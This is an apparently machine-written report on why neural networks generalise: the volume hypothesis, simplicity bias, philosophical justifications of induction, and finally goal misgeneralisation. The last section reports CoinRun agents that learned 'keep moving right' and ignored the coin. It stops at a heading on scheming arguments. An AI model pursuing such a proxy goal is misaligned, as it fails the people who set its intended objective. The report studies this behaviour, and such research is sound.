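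By that measure, wider networks generalised better when trained by gradient descent but not when found by guess and check. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and the same or worse under gradient descent. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the training method and the harm from depth to the design of the network. They also started gradient descent from settings that guess and check had found. Although these settings already fitted every training example, further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases.

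This is strong evidence against premise 3 for very small datasets. Gradient descent consistently found functions that were better than typical, so it wasn't choosing in proportion to volume. But this is much weaker evidence against the idea that volume matters. Guessing between two digits would give 50 per cent accuracy, so guess and check's 82.8 per cent covers about 70 per cent of the distance between chance and the best result. Choosing by volume therefore gives most of the generalisation here, and gradient descent adds the rest.

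### A proof for wide and deep networks

There are proofs as well as experiments for matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which a network multiplies several grids of weights together. The learner sees some entries of a table of numbers, or some combinations of them, and has to work out the rest. Alexander and colleagues analysed this model with both linear and non-linear activations, the operations that a network applies between layers. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, falling to chance in the limit of infinite width, but generalises perfectly in the limit of many layers. To their knowledge, the width result is the first proof that guess and check does worse than gradient descent in a standard model.

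We can see why in the simplest case, with linear layers and weights drawn independently from a bell curve. Suppose the true table has two rows, (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the learner sees every number except the 6. One row is a multiple of the other, so a learner that expects proportional rows can calculate the missing number as 4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

In a wide network with two layers, each number in the table is a sum of contributions from many hidden units. The more units there are, the closer the four numbers come to being independent. When they are fully independent, the three visible numbers don't help guess and check predict the fourth.

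In a deep network, each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply across layers. After enough layers one direction dominates, so nearly every random setting gives a table with almost proportional rows. A setting that gives 2, 4 and 3 in the first three entries will almost certainly give something close to 6 in the last.

Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to favour tables with proportional rows even when the network is wide, so it can succeed where guess and check fails. The narrow-teacher theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues gives a more hopeful result for wide networks, but it relies on weights of exactly zero to switch off surplus units, and with bell-curve weights every unit contributes something.

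### Estimating volumes with a random walk

Guess and check becomes impossibly slow as the training data grow. A random function would correctly label 32 images from two classes about once in four billion draws, and 600 images from ten classes about once in 10^600 draws. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko used a method from physics that estimates volumes without having to find a random draw that fits the training data.

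Each weight in their networks is either 1 or −1. The smallest network, which they call the base model, has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. Suppose we sort these settings into boxes by how many training images and how many test images the network classifies correctly with each one. We want to count the settings in each box, but some boxes hold so many more than others that random draws would only ever land in the largest.

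The Wang–Landau algorithm walks from setting to setting by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of the size of every box. If the current box has an estimate of *g* and the next one has an estimate of *g*′, it makes the move with probability

min(1, g / g′)

so it always moves to a box with a smaller estimate and often refuses to move to one with a larger estimate. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the box it is in by a fixed factor. Large boxes receive more visits at first, because more flips lead to them, so their estimates rise until the reluctance to enter them cancels this advantage. Once the walk visits all the boxes about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true sizes. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller and smaller factors to make the estimates more precise.

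Among the boxes with a perfect training score, the largest gives the test accuracy of a typical setting that fits the training data. The volumes fall so quickly on either side that guess and check would almost certainly find a setting in or near that box. Pakman and colleagues compared this typical accuracy with the results of stochastic gradient descent and full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. The figures for the base model on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, are as follows.

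| Images | Training examples | Typical fitting setting | Stochastic gradient descent | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Stochastic gradient descent's lead over a typical parameter setting that fits the data shrinks from 27.4 percentage points with 30 digits to 6.7 with 600. The researchers conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that volume matters more as data accumulate. They found the same general trend in a deeper network and a wider one, but the lead doesn't shrink at every step. For clothing, for example, the base model's lead rises slightly between 300 and 600 examples.

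The gap narrows with more data, but full-batch gradient descent is still 13.5 points ahead with 600 digits. Measured by the ratio of mistakes, its advantage on the digits grows. A typical fitting setting makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing pictures this ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Part of the narrowing in percentage points is unavoidable, because every method's error shrinks as it gets more data.

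The gap may also be smaller for stochastic gradient descent because it was working less well. Its results with 600 digits varied by about four points between runs, and it did clearly worse than the full-batch version. Poorly tuned training made guess and check look competitive in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, and something similar could be happening here. Both versions store an ordinary number for each weight and run the network with a binary version of that number, because ordinary gradient descent can't make small changes to a weight that is always 1 or −1.

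The effects of width and depth on guess and check differ so much between studies that no general rule has emerged.

| Study | Type of network | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Small ReLU networks, up to 32 examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Binary weights, 30 to 600 examples | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |

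### Typical settings that match or beat training

Other researchers have found cases where typical settings do as well as trained ones. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied the Wang–Landau method to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Typical settings with no training errors had very high test accuracy, which rose with the number of layers.

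Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more models and larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's group estimated volumes with molecular dynamics, a technique physicists developed to simulate moving atoms. In many of the group's models, the typical setting with a low training loss generalised as well as those found by carefully tuned stochastic gradient descent, or better. Yang and colleagues called this the high-entropy advantage, since entropy in physics is the logarithm of a volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

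Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains why Yang's group and Peleg and Hein reached opposite conclusions. Their own results fit this, but the two earlier studies also differed in what they counted as fitting the data. Peleg and Hein accepted any setting that gave the right answers, while Yang's group required a low training loss, which usually excludes settings that get the answers right by only a small margin. This stricter condition could raise the typical accuracy even with the same amount of data. Varying the condition and the amount of data separately would show how much each contributes.

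Equal test accuracy doesn't establish premise 3 either. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared typical networks with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds generalised well, and both then had to memorise new examples with noisy answers. The typical networks kept a test accuracy of about 95 per cent on the original task, while the trained ones dropped to about 75 per cent. If training had drawn its settings in proportion to volume, the two groups should have reacted similarly. Training had instead found settings that computed much the same function in an unusual and more fragile way.

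This difference matters little for the volume argument as stated, because premise 3 is about functions. It does matter when using volumes to predict how a network will respond to further training.

### Good solutions with little volume

If volume explains why training finds good solutions, it should also explain why training on very little data doesn't find them. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their volumes, all measured on the same small training set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 images could have found it too.

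The researchers' standard network got 97.7 per cent of test images right after training on the full set, and 67.5 per cent after training on a thousandth of it, or 60 images. But when they measured volume using only those 60 images, the better solution had a much smaller volume. They found the same pattern in other image collections. Adding training data shrank the regions around nearly all solutions, but it shrank those around bad solutions faster, until a region that had been relatively small became the largest.

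These results support premise 3, because training usually ended at the solution with the most volume among those that fit the data. They also show that the volume hypothesis fails when there are too few examples, as the toy calculation with a 20-bit target suggested.

There were exceptions when the task was to separate two spirals or do arithmetic with remainders and the training set was large. In these cases, training ended at solutions with less volume than others that also fitted. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these lower-volume solutions that together they have the most volume. This is possible, but they didn't count them, and the hypothesis is hard to test if it can appeal to uncounted solutions whenever a measurement goes against it.

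The arithmetic task also shows grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. When the researchers extended training from 500 passes through the data to 5,000, test accuracy rose sharply while the volume around the network's setting steadily fell. They point out that the final network uses a simple method, so here a simple solution had a smaller measured volume than the memorised one before it.

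That result counts against premise 2 only if the measurements are reliable, and they have the usual flaws of measuring along random straight lines. Each estimate depends almost entirely on the longest of the 500 lines the researchers tried. They argue that the differences in image networks are too large for these errors to matter. For the spirals and the arithmetic, retraining from different random starts changed the volume about as much as changing the amount of data did.

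### Generalising well depends on the target

The volume hypothesis requires settings to generalise well, but the same setting can generalise well for one true function and badly for another. In the invented example with three-digit inputs, "copy the first digit" had half of the fitting volume and "follow the majority" had a fifth.

Guess and check gets an average of 65 per cent right on the two unseen inputs if the true function is "copy the first digit", but 35 per cent if it is "follow the majority", which gives the opposite answer for both. The network, its volumes and the training data are the same in both cases.

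Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. If simple functions have more volume, and the true function is simple in the same sense, then with enough data, most of the parameter settings that fit the data will compute the true function or something close to it. An experiment that confirms the volume hypothesis for handwritten digits tests premises 2 and 4 together. It can't show whether a network prefers simple functions in general or only the kinds of function that suit digits.

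By the no-free-lunch theorem, if gradient descent does better than guess and check on one target, it must do worse on some other target that fits the same examples. So if part of a network's success comes from a bias toward large margins, for instance, then to explain that success we must say why both large margins and simplicity help on real tasks.

Either premise 3 or the volume hypothesis can also be true without the other. In a network with very large tanh weights, nearly every function has a similar volume, so training that followed volume exactly would generalise badly. Typical settings could also generalise well while training found even better ones, and the evidence suggests this happens for small image tasks with enough data. In that case, premise 3 is only roughly true, and trained networks generalise better than the volume argument predicts.

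### What happens in large models

All the direct tests involve tiny problems. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. Pakman and colleagues used up to 600, with networks of up to about 152,000 binary weights, and their longest run took 645 hours. The comparison by Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 images, but only by replacing finite networks with an infinitely wide approximation. Today's language models have many billions of weights and learn from trillions of words.

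The data cover only three sizes of training set, the largest with 600 examples, so we can't tell whether the gap between typical and trained settings would keep shrinking until volume predicts nearly everything, or level off. Larger models also have more weights as well as more data. If guess and check gets worse with width, as it does in matrix factorisation, the extra weights could widen the gap while the extra data narrow it.

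The test is also harder to define for a language model. An image classifier can get every training example right, so we can compare it with other parameter settings that do the same. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, and a language model normally doesn't fit its training text exactly. Researchers would have to choose a level of loss that counts as fitting, and the typical setting could change with that choice. The tasks tested so far also have at most ten possible labels or a single short rule to learn, whereas a language model learns many skills at once. The relative influence of volume and the training method may differ between those skills.

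## Whether a preference for simple functions justifies induction

If the first three premises of the volume argument are true, a network that fits its training data will probably compute a function with a large volume, and this function will probably be simple. We can infer from this what the network will predict about new cases, but not whether its predictions will be right. The volumes depend on the network's design and the distribution of its weights, not on what the network is learning about.

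Premise 4, that the functions worth learning are simple in the same sense, is the missing claim about the world. Where this premise is false, a preference for simple functions can lead a network to the wrong answer even though the network fits every training example.

### When the simpler function is wrong

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained networks on pictures made of two tiles, a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Both tiles matched the label, so "the label depends on the digit" and "the label depends on the photograph" fitted the training data equally well. The researchers then tested the networks on two sets of pictures, one in which only the digit matched the label and the photograph came from a random class, and one in which only the photograph matched.

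Networks with ReLU units learned to use the digit and ignore the photograph. When only the photograph matched the label, they got about 10 per cent of the pictures right, no better than guessing. Digits are much easier for these networks to tell apart than photographs, so the networks had found the simpler of the two functions. That function was right for one test set but useless for the other, and no one could have known from the training data or the volumes which test was coming.

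The researchers also searched for activation functions to replace ReLUs. One that they tuned for photographs made the networks rely more on the photographs, but after long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the one direction in which the classes separate, even if more complex features would make it much more robust.

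The collages are artificial, but Teney and colleagues found a similar mismatch in sixteen ordinary tabular datasets. In these, a small change in the input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify cases through a series of questions. Tuned activation functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn functions with sharper changes. The best level of complexity differed between datasets. On 22 tasks such as addition with remainders, a single activation function tuned for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent.

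Complexity in these experiments meant how much a network's output rises and falls between two inputs. Addition with remainders is complex by this measure, but a one-line program can compute it. The arithmetic tasks are therefore evidence that ReLU networks favour a different kind of simplicity from the kind the true functions have, not that these functions have long descriptions. Premise 4 fails because of the words "in the same sense".

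Simplicity may still usually be a good guide, but examples like these show that this claim needs support. People have tried to support it in several ways.

### Probabilities that must add up to one

Arithmetic alone might support a preference for simple hypotheses. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a million hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a million or more. If there are infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many at each level of complexity, then every hypothesis beyond some level of complexity has a probability below one in a million. The same is true for any other threshold, so anyone who spreads belief over infinitely many hypotheses must eventually give less to the complex ones.

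This is correct, but it puts almost no limit on what we may believe. Suppose we list the hypotheses from simplest to most complex and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. We then reverse the probabilities of the first million, so that the millionth hypothesis gets 1/2 and the simplest gets 1/2 to the power of a million. The probabilities still add up to 1, and they still decline from the million-and-first hypothesis onwards. We could do the same with the first trillion. All the hypotheses that anyone will ever write down fit within some finite stretch of the list, and within that stretch we can favour the complex ones as strongly as we like.

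The argument also works for any other way of ordering hypotheses that puts finitely many at each level. If we rank them by length in a language with words for "grue" and "bleen", the long ones must eventually have low probability too. The argument doesn't apply to finite sets of hypotheses. There are only 256 functions from three binary digits to one, so we can give them all the same probability.

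Perhaps the true functions in the world are drawn from some probability distribution. Sufficiently complex functions must then be rare in the world as well, but "sufficiently complex" could mean more complex than any function we will ever meet.

### Simplicity as the price of a guarantee

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses declining weights in a more modest argument. He wants to justify a version of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler explanations, without assuming that the truth is simple.

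His argument concerns the capacity of a class of functions, meaning the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible labelling. Suppose a learner considers an infinite series of classes, each with limited capacity, and gives each class a weight *w* so that the weights add up to at most 1. With *m* training examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that every function in every class satisfies

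error on new cases ≤ training error + c × √((capacity − log w − log δ) / m)

where *c* is a constant. The learner picks the function for which the right-hand side is smallest, and so accepts a slightly worse fit in return for a class with a lower capacity or a higher weight. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants this guarantee has to make such a trade. If only a complex function predicts well, the learner will see a high training error in the low-capacity classes and will know that it is doing badly.

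This guarantee justifies naming few candidate functions in advance, but it doesn't determine which ones to name, so it doesn't justify a preference for simple functions as such. Three polynomials with a thousand terms each form a class with a capacity of at most 1, because labelling two inputs in every possible way takes four functions. The class of all straight lines that divide a plane has a capacity of 3, so the guarantee is tighter for the three polynomials, even though each is more complex than a line. Sterkenburg accepts that a class of a few very complex functions has a small capacity.

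*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that the word "simplicity" in such arguments is too vague to guide decisions. Capacity is precise, but only because it describes whole classes of functions and ignores how simple each function is. The guarantee also assumes that training cases and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, so it presupposes much of the uniformity Hume asked about.

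### Flexible models and thinly spread predictions

Another argument comes from the British scientist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist David MacKay. A flexible model fits many possible data sets, so it can assign only a little probability to each, while a rigid model can assign more to each of the few it fits. If the observed data are among those few, they support the rigid model more strongly. MacKay emphasised that the argument doesn't require any initial preference for simpler models.

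In the three-digit example from the start of the report, six of the eight outputs are known, and they fit both "copy the first digit" and "follow the majority". Suppose one model allows only the six functions that copy or reverse one of the three digits, and another allows all 256 functions, with every function in a model equally likely. Only one of the six functions fits the observations, so the observations have probability 1/6 under the first model. Four of the 256 fit, so the observations have probability 4/256, or 1/64, under the second.

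If the two models started with equal probability, the one-digit model now has a probability of

(1/6) / (1/6 + 1/64) ≈ 0.91

The simpler model predicts that the unseen input 100 will give the output 1, while the flexible model gives both outputs equal probability. Together, the two models give the output 1 a probability of about 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when all 256 functions had equal weight. The mathematics therefore seems to have produced a preference for a simple rule.

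But we could have started with a different rigid model, in which the output is the majority of the three digits, possibly after flipping some of them. This model allows eight functions, and again exactly one fits the observations.

| Models that start with equal probability | Probability that 100 gives 1 |
|---|---|
| One digit, any function | 96% |
| Majority vote, any function | 6% |
| One digit, majority vote, any function | 57% |

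Both rigid models beat the flexible one for the same reason, but they make opposite predictions. The argument favours whichever small families of functions we chose to list separately. If we listed a family containing a single bizarre function, and that function fitted the data, the family would beat both rigid models.

The initial preference that the argument was supposed to avoid is hidden in the equal weights. Half of the probability went to a family of six functions, so each of those six started with about 44 times the probability of a function outside the family. Treating the two models equally is another use of the principle of indifference, and treating the functions equally would have given a different result.

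Models with continuous parameters also require a choice of which parameter values to allow at the start, and this choice affects the penalty for flexibility. Suppose the data determine a slope to within a range 0.02 wide. If the model originally allowed any slope between −1 and 1 with equal probability, the penalty is a factor of 100. If it allowed slopes between −1,000 and 1,000, the penalty is a factor of 100,000, though the data and the fitted line are the same. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, objects more generally that Bayesians who give the simplest hypothesis the highest starting probability presuppose a solution to the problem, when they should give an independent reason to think simpler hypotheses more probable.

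The volume argument has much the same structure as this one. A function has an advantage if many parameter settings compute it, because the weights then don't have to be precise to fit the data. When engineers choose the distribution of the weights, they also choose a prior over functions, whether or not they think of it that way.

### What Solomonoff's guarantee depends on

Solomonoff's predictor gives short programs more probability, and it eventually succeeds on every sequence that a computer can generate. This looks like a proof that preferring simplicity is right, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has done much to develop the theory, seems to take it this way. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he writes that simple explanations are more likely to lead to correct predictions, and he describes science as the application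 of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg, in his chapter on Solomonoff induction, argues that the predictor is guaranteed to succeed because every computable hypothesis, including the right one, starts with some weight above zero, and not because simple hypotheses start with more. Suppose we swap the weights of a 10-bit program and a 1,000-bit program. The limit on the predictor's extra loss rises from 10 bits to 1,000 on a sequence that the short program generates, and falls from 1,000 bits to 10 on one that the long program generates. The new predictor still eventually succeeds on both.

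He adds that the link with short programs depends on how we describe the predictors. Solomonoff fed his machine random programs generated by flipping a fair coin. If we used a biased coin instead, a program's probability would depend on which bits it contains as well as on its length. Yet across all suitable universal machines, both methods give exactly the same collection of predictors.

A defender can reply that we only ever see finite sequences, so the order of the weights matters a great deal in practice. A predictor that gives the right program a weight of 2 to the power of minus a trillion will succeed eventually, but too late for anyone to benefit. This is a fair point, but favouring short programs saves time only if the program behind the data is short, which is premise 4.

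Putnam's diagonal argument, which showed that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, applies to every attempt to find one usable learning method that works everywhere. For example, Laplace's rule of succession predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). An opponent can defeat it by always choosing the less probable outcome, or tails when there is a tie. The rule starts with a tie, so the first outcome is tails. The rule then gives tails a probability of 2/3, so the opponent chooses heads, which restores the tie. The outcomes therefore alternate between tails and heads forever. This pattern is easy to continue, but the rule never gives the correct outcome a probability above one half.

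If we replace the rule with one that detects alternation, the opponent can defeat the new rule with another sequence. Every usable method therefore fails on some computable pattern that another usable method would predict.

Supporters of Solomonoff's theory often suggest using an approximation that a computer can run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this conflicts with their answer to the objection that the theory's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine. They answer that different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run, but different computable approximations don't always converge.

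Sterkenburg goes further and says that for any prediction method a computer can run, we can choose a universal machine and limits on its resources so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's method therefore rules out no computable method unless we first have a reason to prefer one machine to the others.

### The appeal to past success

Most people who trust simple rules would probably give the more ordinary reason that simple rules have worked well so far. Bonk thinks scientists even come to regard a type of formula as simple because it has often been successful. Straight lines have been useful in every quantitative science, and electrical engineers find sine waves simple because they use them all the time. He also mentions two formulas that biologists use for the growth of female salmon. Both have the same number of adjustable parameters,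 but they don't strike people as equally simple, so simplicity can't depend only on the number of parameters.

On this account, "the simplest formula that fits is the most likely to be true" means roughly "the type of formula that has succeeded most often is the most likely to succeed again". Bonk points out that this is ordinary induction from past cases. Simplicity is therefore evidence if induction is justified, but it can't help justify induction.

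One defence of induction is that it has often led to true conclusions, so it will probably do so again. Hume objected that this argument is circular. Bonk notes that it is what philosophers call rule-circular, meaning that the argument uses the rule it defends, although its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Some philosophers accept this, because they hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer can prove that the method is reliable.

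Bad rules can pass the same test. Suppose someone always expects the opposite of what has happened before. Her method has nearly always failed, so by her own rule she should conclude that it is about to start working. Her argument has the same form as ours, so someone who didn't already trust one of the rules couldn't use these arguments to choose between them. If only reliable methods justify beliefs, one of us is justified and the other isn't, but neither of us can find out which by examining our own argument.

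The past success of preferring simple functions is also ambiguous evidence, because the policy "prefer simple functions until next year and complex ones afterwards" would have made the same choice in every past case. We can conclude that preferring simple functions will keep working only if we have already set aside this second policy. Goodman raised the same problem with "green" and "grue".

### Simple in which language?

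Goodman's problem is usually posed about words, but it also arises for mathematical descriptions. Bonk gives the example of a sine wave, which needs infinitely many terms and counts as extremely complex if we build functions by adding up powers of *x*, but needs only one term if we build them by adding up waves.

Network designs differ in a similar way. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on strings of the letters *a* and *b*. Every training string started with *b* and contained an even number of *a*s. The researchers then gave the networks the beginnings of new strings to complete, some of which started with *a*. These broke the first rule, but a network could still follow the second by making the total number of *a*s even.

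| Network | Even number of *a*s, normal beginnings | Even number of *a*s, rule-breaking beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.6% | 86.2% |
| Mamba | 63.4% | 59.1% |
| Transformer | 39.3% | 44.5% |
| Random letters | 50.0% | 50.0% |

An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, so it can track whether the number of *a*s is odd or even by flipping one stored value at each *a*. A transformer compares all the symbols so far with one another, and other researchers have found that it does this kind of counting poorly. Mamba, a newer design, also keeps a running memory. All three had almost the same average loss on test strings, so the loss did not reveal the difference between them. The transformer's results also varied enormously between five training runs, so its averages are a poor guide to any single run.

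This language belongs to the simplest type in the standard classification of artificial languages. The experiment also included four languages of more complex types, and the transformer did better on those than any other network. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a rational learner should extend the simplest theory that fits its training data, but which theory counts as simplest seems to depend on the learner. The experiment measured success rates rather than volumes, so training may account for part of the difference.

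We can even build a network for which "grue" is as simple as "green" is for an ordinary one. We start with any network that receives the date and a description of an emerald and outputs "green" or "blue". After its last layer, we add a fixed step that swaps the two answers for every date after *t*. Each parameter setting that used to compute "always green" now answers "green" before *t* and "blue" afterwards, so the grue rule now has the volume that the green rule had, and vice versa.

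The extra step may seem artificial, and it does make the network physically larger, a kind of difference that Goodman's critics could not cite against the word "grue". But this is a reason to trust the ordinary network only if smaller devices tend to match the truth better, which is another version of premise 4, applied to engineering instead of language. Goodman's own solution was that "green" has a better claim than "grue" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Bonk's account of simplicity similarly relies on past success.

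### Networks that people kept because they worked

Researchers also arrived at today's networks by trying many designs and keeping those that generalised well. Teney and colleagues think this explains why ReLUs suit images so well, since the field developed largely by trial and error on image tasks. When they started their search from a ReLU and tuned it for classifying images, they got a slightly smoother curve that was already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved.

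If so, premise 4 may be true of popular networks partly because people discarded the networks for which it was false. The volumes of a modern network would then contain evidence about the world, even though we can calculate them without any data. Wolpert similarly argues that scientists' preference for testing models on data held back from training must correspond to some assumption about which functions are likely to be true.

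Selection of this kind can add only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose engineers try a thousand designs and keep the one that gives the true function the largest volume. That volume can't exceed the total for all thousand designs, so selection can raise it to at most a thousand times the average, a gain of about 10 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the correct labels for collections of pictures had many orders of magnitude more volume than random labels, so selection from a thousand designs could explain only a small part of the match. Most of it must come from features the designs shared.

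Some of those features also reflect what people already knew. Convolutional networks apply the same weights across the whole picture, because their inventors knew that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Other features, such as a tendency to treat similar inputs similarly, may suit many parts of the world even though nobody planned it. This history explains fairly well why networks generalise, but it justifies expecting them to keep generalising only if future tasks resemble the ones that shaped the designs.

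### Justification relative to assumptions

One response is to stop looking for a justification that makes no assumptions. Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesians, which he associates with the philosopher Colin Howson. On this view, rationality requires us to keep our probabilities consistent and to update them in a particular way when we see new data, but it doesn't determine which probabilities we start with. These express assumptions that will suit some circumstances and not others. Induction then resembles deductive logic, which takes us from premises to conclusions but doesn't supply the premises.

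Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply the same idea to machine learning. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes only data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods also take a model that a person has chosen, and that we should ask only that a method do as well as possible relative to that model. This restores the difference between cross-validation and anti-cross-validation, because only cross-validation reliably finds a good function among the candidates we give it. They also reject the idea, which they find in Hume, that all induction must rest on one general principle about nature, and hold that our assumptions can differ from one problem to the next.

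On this view, it is enough to give a conditional guarantee and state the condition honestly. The volume argument can provide such a guarantee: if the true function takes up at least 2^(−*k*) of a network's settings, guess and check needs a number of independent examples roughly proportional to *k*. The true function must have a reasonable share of the volume, and we may have good evidence for that in a particular case without claiming that the world is simple in general. A sceptic will ask what justifies using that evidence, and the answer will involve earlier inductions with assumptions of their own. Defenders of the view accept this. They don't claim to have answered Hume, and they think the justification he wanted isn't available.

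### Following whichever method does best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks we can do better. His proposal, meta-induction, develops an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach argued that we can't show that induction will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it will succeed if any method does.

Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. Someone who follows his advice gives more weight to the available forecasters that have done better so far. In one version, she starts with equal weights and multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. With ten forecasters, her total log loss then exceeds that of the best one by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. This bound holds however long she continues and whatever the world is like. It doesn't depend on nature being uniform, so it avoids Hume's circle.

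The argument then adds that inductive methods, including those of science, have so far predicted better than their rivals, so a person who follows the records should use them now. Success here means only doing about as well as the best method available, and all ten forecasters might predict badly. Putnam's argument also shows that if the list included every method a computer can run, no computer could combine them.

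The proof also establishes little about the very next case. Suppose there are only two forecasters, which start with equal weights and predict the color of emeralds, one using "green" and the other using "grue". Both have perfect records until time *t*, so their weights are still equal, and the combined prediction gives a probability of one half that the first emerald after *t* is green. Observing that emerald shows which forecaster is right and adds one bit to the combined forecaster's loss. One bit is very little over a lifetime of predictions, but Hume's question was about the next case, such as the next loaf of bread.

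Applied to the volume argument, this gives a reason to rely on networks that favour simple functions for as long as they have the better record. It would equally support networks that favoured complex functions if their record were better.

### Whether the world is mostly simple

Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues defend premise 4 directly, as a claim about the data people actually encounter. According to Teney and colleagues, they argue that deep learning is converging on a few designs that work in many fields because real data tend to be simple and networks share that tendency. Mészáros and colleagues report that Goldblum, Wilson and colleagues also found that even language models with random weights favour outputs of low complexity. This view would succeed by establishing a true and well-supported generalisation about the world, broad enough to explain why the same kind of learner can handle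 pictures, text and molecules.

The first part of the claim is well supported for data we already have. Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves, so a file that can be compressed by thousands of bits almost certainly didn't come from a process that makes all strings equally likely. Teney and colleagues accept that the preference for simplicity works well on average, and present their tables and arithmetic tasks as exceptions.

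It is harder to say how general the pattern is, because people collect data where they expect to find something to learn. Researchers test networks on pictures of animals far more often than on coin tosses, so the success of networks on standard datasets may exaggerate how much of the world is simple. The relevant kind of simplicity also needs a definition that doesn't change from one network to another. Sterkenburg argues that work treating the bias of networks as a stand-in for Solomonoff's lacks such a definition. He finds the match between the networks' bias and real data interesting, but regards it as a starting point for asking which kinds of data suit that bias.

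Researchers can answer that question by experiment, one kind of data at a time. Their answers are generalisations from the data they examined, so anyone who applies them to new data assumes that the new data are similar.

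## Whether simple goals and policies have more realisations

A network trained to play a game may do well on every training level and then do something unwanted on a new one. Some writers on AI safety try to predict such behaviour by counting the goals that a trained system could have, much as the volume argument counts the parameter settings that compute a function.

### Goals that fit the same training

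A policy is a function from situations to actions. In a video game, the situation might be the picture on the screen and the action a button press. Like any other function, a policy has a volume. A goal is what someone describes a policy as pursuing, such as collecting coins.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a network that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to a reward become more likely. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else in new levels, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally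 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The goals "get the coin" and "keep moving right" lead to the same behaviour in every training level, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. "Reach the wall" fits the training equally well. To distinguish "keep moving right" from "reach the wall", the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time.

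| Possible goal | Training levels | Coin somewhere else | Passable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes right | Goes to the wall | Runs through the wall |

An agent's score does not always show which goal it learned. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is not clear evidence that the agent was partly looking for coins.

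Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on its inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, for example because they involve simpler features, and they cite Valle Pérez and colleagues on simplicity bias.

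More varied training can remove the ambiguity. When the coin was in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in new levels.

### Three arguments about scheming

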